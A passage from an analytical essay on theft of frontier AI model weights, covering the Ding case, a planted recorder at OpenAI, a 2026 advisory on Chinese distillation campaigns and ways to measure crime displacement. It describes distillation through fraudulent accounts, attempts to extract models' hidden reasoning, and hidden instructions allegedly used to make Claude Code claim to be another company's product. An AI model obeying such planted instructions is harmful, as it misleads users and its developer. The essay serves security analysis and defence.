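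The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, which take up only a few megabytes as text. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights for months would therefore not have slowed Ding. According to the 2024 indictment, he also pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade secret convictions stand.

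On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The sentence also included a fine, reported as $2,500 by Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* and as $25,000 by Business Today. Ding is appealing the conviction.

In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected to it. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The US government can impose sanctions without a trial, but these came more than two and a half years after Ding's arrest.

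### A recorder in the conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in the company's executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. The company often used the room to discuss unpublished research and product plans, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026).

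The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Prosecutors say that the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there and had used an internal tool to ask where executives worked. They also say that security staff found a second recorder in the engineer's bag. The engineer later pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

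Whoever planted the recorder, it could have picked up information that no protection on the weights covers. A rival who heard a discussion of why one training method failed and another worked might save months of experiments without gaining access to a server.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

Distillation has become a public dispute between the United States and China. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

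On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory, which named six companies and the American models those companies had allegedly copied from.

| Company | Alleged period | American models | Abilities or data sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT-4 and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude up to Fable 5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, training methods |
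| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini up to 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Coding, agent tasks |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data |

The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Besides using resellers, the companies allegedly used cloud providers and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for developers to share. Some tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning and checked the quality of the answers in case the provider had tampered with them. MiniMax allegedly used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

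Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used the listed models by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on its list came out. GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that would not explain the mid-2025 end date. Moonshot's list also includes an OpenAI model whose weights anyone may download. These problems make the advisory a less reliable record of who copied what and when, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

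China rejected the accusations the next day. The Commerce Ministry called them groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It also accused Washington of "double standards" and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The six companies did not immediately comment (Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*).

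CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that, in an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. American companies do distill models, often their own. The disagreement is over using false accounts to distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

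### What distillation yields

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 gives an idea of how much ability distillation can transfer. The company trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the distilled model scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. The same Alibaba model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. On graduate-level science questions, the distilled model scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%.

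Distillation closed most of the gap in mathematics and about 40% of it in science. An outsider would probably do worse, because DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning and American providers often hide their models' reasoning. These tests also had short, checkable answers. Skill at long tasks that require an agent to recover from its own mistakes may be harder to copy.

A working copy of the weights has all of the original's abilities from the first day and doesn't require a training cluster. Thieves can also copy a model before its developer releases it, whereas a distiller has to wait until it can query the model.

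But distillation is cheap and carries little risk. If the 16 million answers Anthropic counted averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would cost about $320,000 at the current price of Claude Opus 5.5. The thief in the earlier payoff example spends $20 million on an attempt with a one-in-five chance of success.

A rival that can distill a model gains less from stealing its weights. Suppose a working copy is worth $500 million to a rival, and distillation would bring it $300 million of that. Stealing the weights as well would add only $200 million. With the earlier figures, the expected gain from theft falls from $55 million to $1 million (0.2 × 0.9 × $200 million − $35 million).

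If developers stopped distillation completely, the gain from stealing the weights would rise back to $55 million. Blocking distillation can therefore push thieves toward the weights, and Anthropic has acknowledged that closing other routes makes weight theft comparatively more attractive. Developers should protect the weights better before they crack down hard on distillation, or at least at the same time.

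The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers works like an ink tag, spoiling the stolen goods instead of locking them up, but an innocent customer whose account looks suspicious could also get worse answers. If providers block direct requests, distillers can buy other people's conversations with the models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop.

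### Substitutes are not proof of displacement

These cases show that people can profit from a developer's work without stealing its weights, but not that better protection of the weights pushed anyone to do so. Ding wanted to build computing platforms, and a Google model would have been little help with that. Distilling American models was cheap, so Chinese companies had good reason to do it however well the owners guarded the weights. Nobody has established in court who planted the recorder at OpenAI, or why.

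The Cathedral intrusion comes closer to real displacement. Anthropic says Cathedral turned to outside software only after failing to break into Anthropic's own. If so, good protection moved the attack elsewhere. But Cathedral was testing what it could reach, and there is no sign that it would otherwise have taken the weights.

### Better and worse alternatives

A shift to slower copying would be benign, because it gives the owner more chances to notice. A switch to rented access is usually benign too, since the developer can still refuse requests and close the account.

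Distillation is harder to judge. A distilled model arrives later and is less complete than a stolen copy, which helps the owner and anyone defending against misuse. But several of the companies accused of distillation publish their models' weights, so abilities that a spy agency would have kept to itself may end up available to criminals. Distillation is therefore a better outcome than theft for someone worried mainly about espionage, but it could be worse for someone worried about fraud or biological weapons.

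Stealing research ideas does less immediate damage than stealing weights but may matter for longer. A stolen model can be out of date within months, while a good training method can improve several generations of models. A shift from stealing weights to stealing ideas would reduce the harm done by criminals, who can't use the ideas, but might increase the harm done by a state with a large laboratory.

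If thieves turned to a less secure developer, the harm would depend on how capable that developer's model was. Stealing an equally capable model would do about as much damage as stealing the original target, but to a different owner.

The clearest malign shift would be from attacking computers to attacking people. Immobilizers led some British car thieves to break into houses for the keys, which put them in the same building as the owners. If the only practical way to get a model is through an employee, a state may threaten that employee or their relatives abroad. Requiring several people to approve access makes threatening one person less useful, but gives the thief more people to threaten. Developers that rely on such rules should protect the staff involved, keep their names out of systems outsiders can reach, and give them a way to report threats without risking their jobs.

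### How to tell whether theft has moved

Criminologists can measure displacement by comparing three areas: the protected one, a neighboring one and an unaffected one. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a formula for this in 2003:

quotient = (N₁ ÷ C₁ − N₀ ÷ C₀) ÷ (P₁ ÷ C₁ − P₀ ÷ C₀)

P, N and C are the numbers of crimes in the protected, neighboring and unaffected areas, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the measure. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rise from 50 to 60 next door and stay at 200 in the unaffected area. The quotient is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (0.30 − 0.50), or −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved next door. When burglaries fall in the protected area, as they do here, a positive quotient means diffusion, and one below −1 means the measure made things worse overall.

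Nobody can calculate displacement for frontier weights, because there are no confirmed thefts to count. Developers could instead count attempts by recording attacks on the servers that hold weights, attacks through suppliers, suspicious approaches to employees, applicants with false identities, stolen access keys and accounts used for distillation. They would also need to record when each protection took effect. If developers adopted the same protection at different times, researchers could compare those developers, as they did with car models that got immobilizers in different years.

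The counts would need careful interpretation, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more attempts even if the true number stays the same, and AI is making many kinds of attack easier at once. Companies may also be reluctant to admit how often attackers get in, so an independent body might have to collect the figures in confidence.

A group of developers could test for displacement by setting up decoy servers with worthless files that look like model weights. They would randomly assign stronger protection to some of the servers and see whether blocked intruders left or tried another one. The experiment would mostly record the behavior of criminals and less careful spies. If an intelligence service gave up on hacking and recruited an engineer instead, the developers might not find out until the engineer was put on trial.
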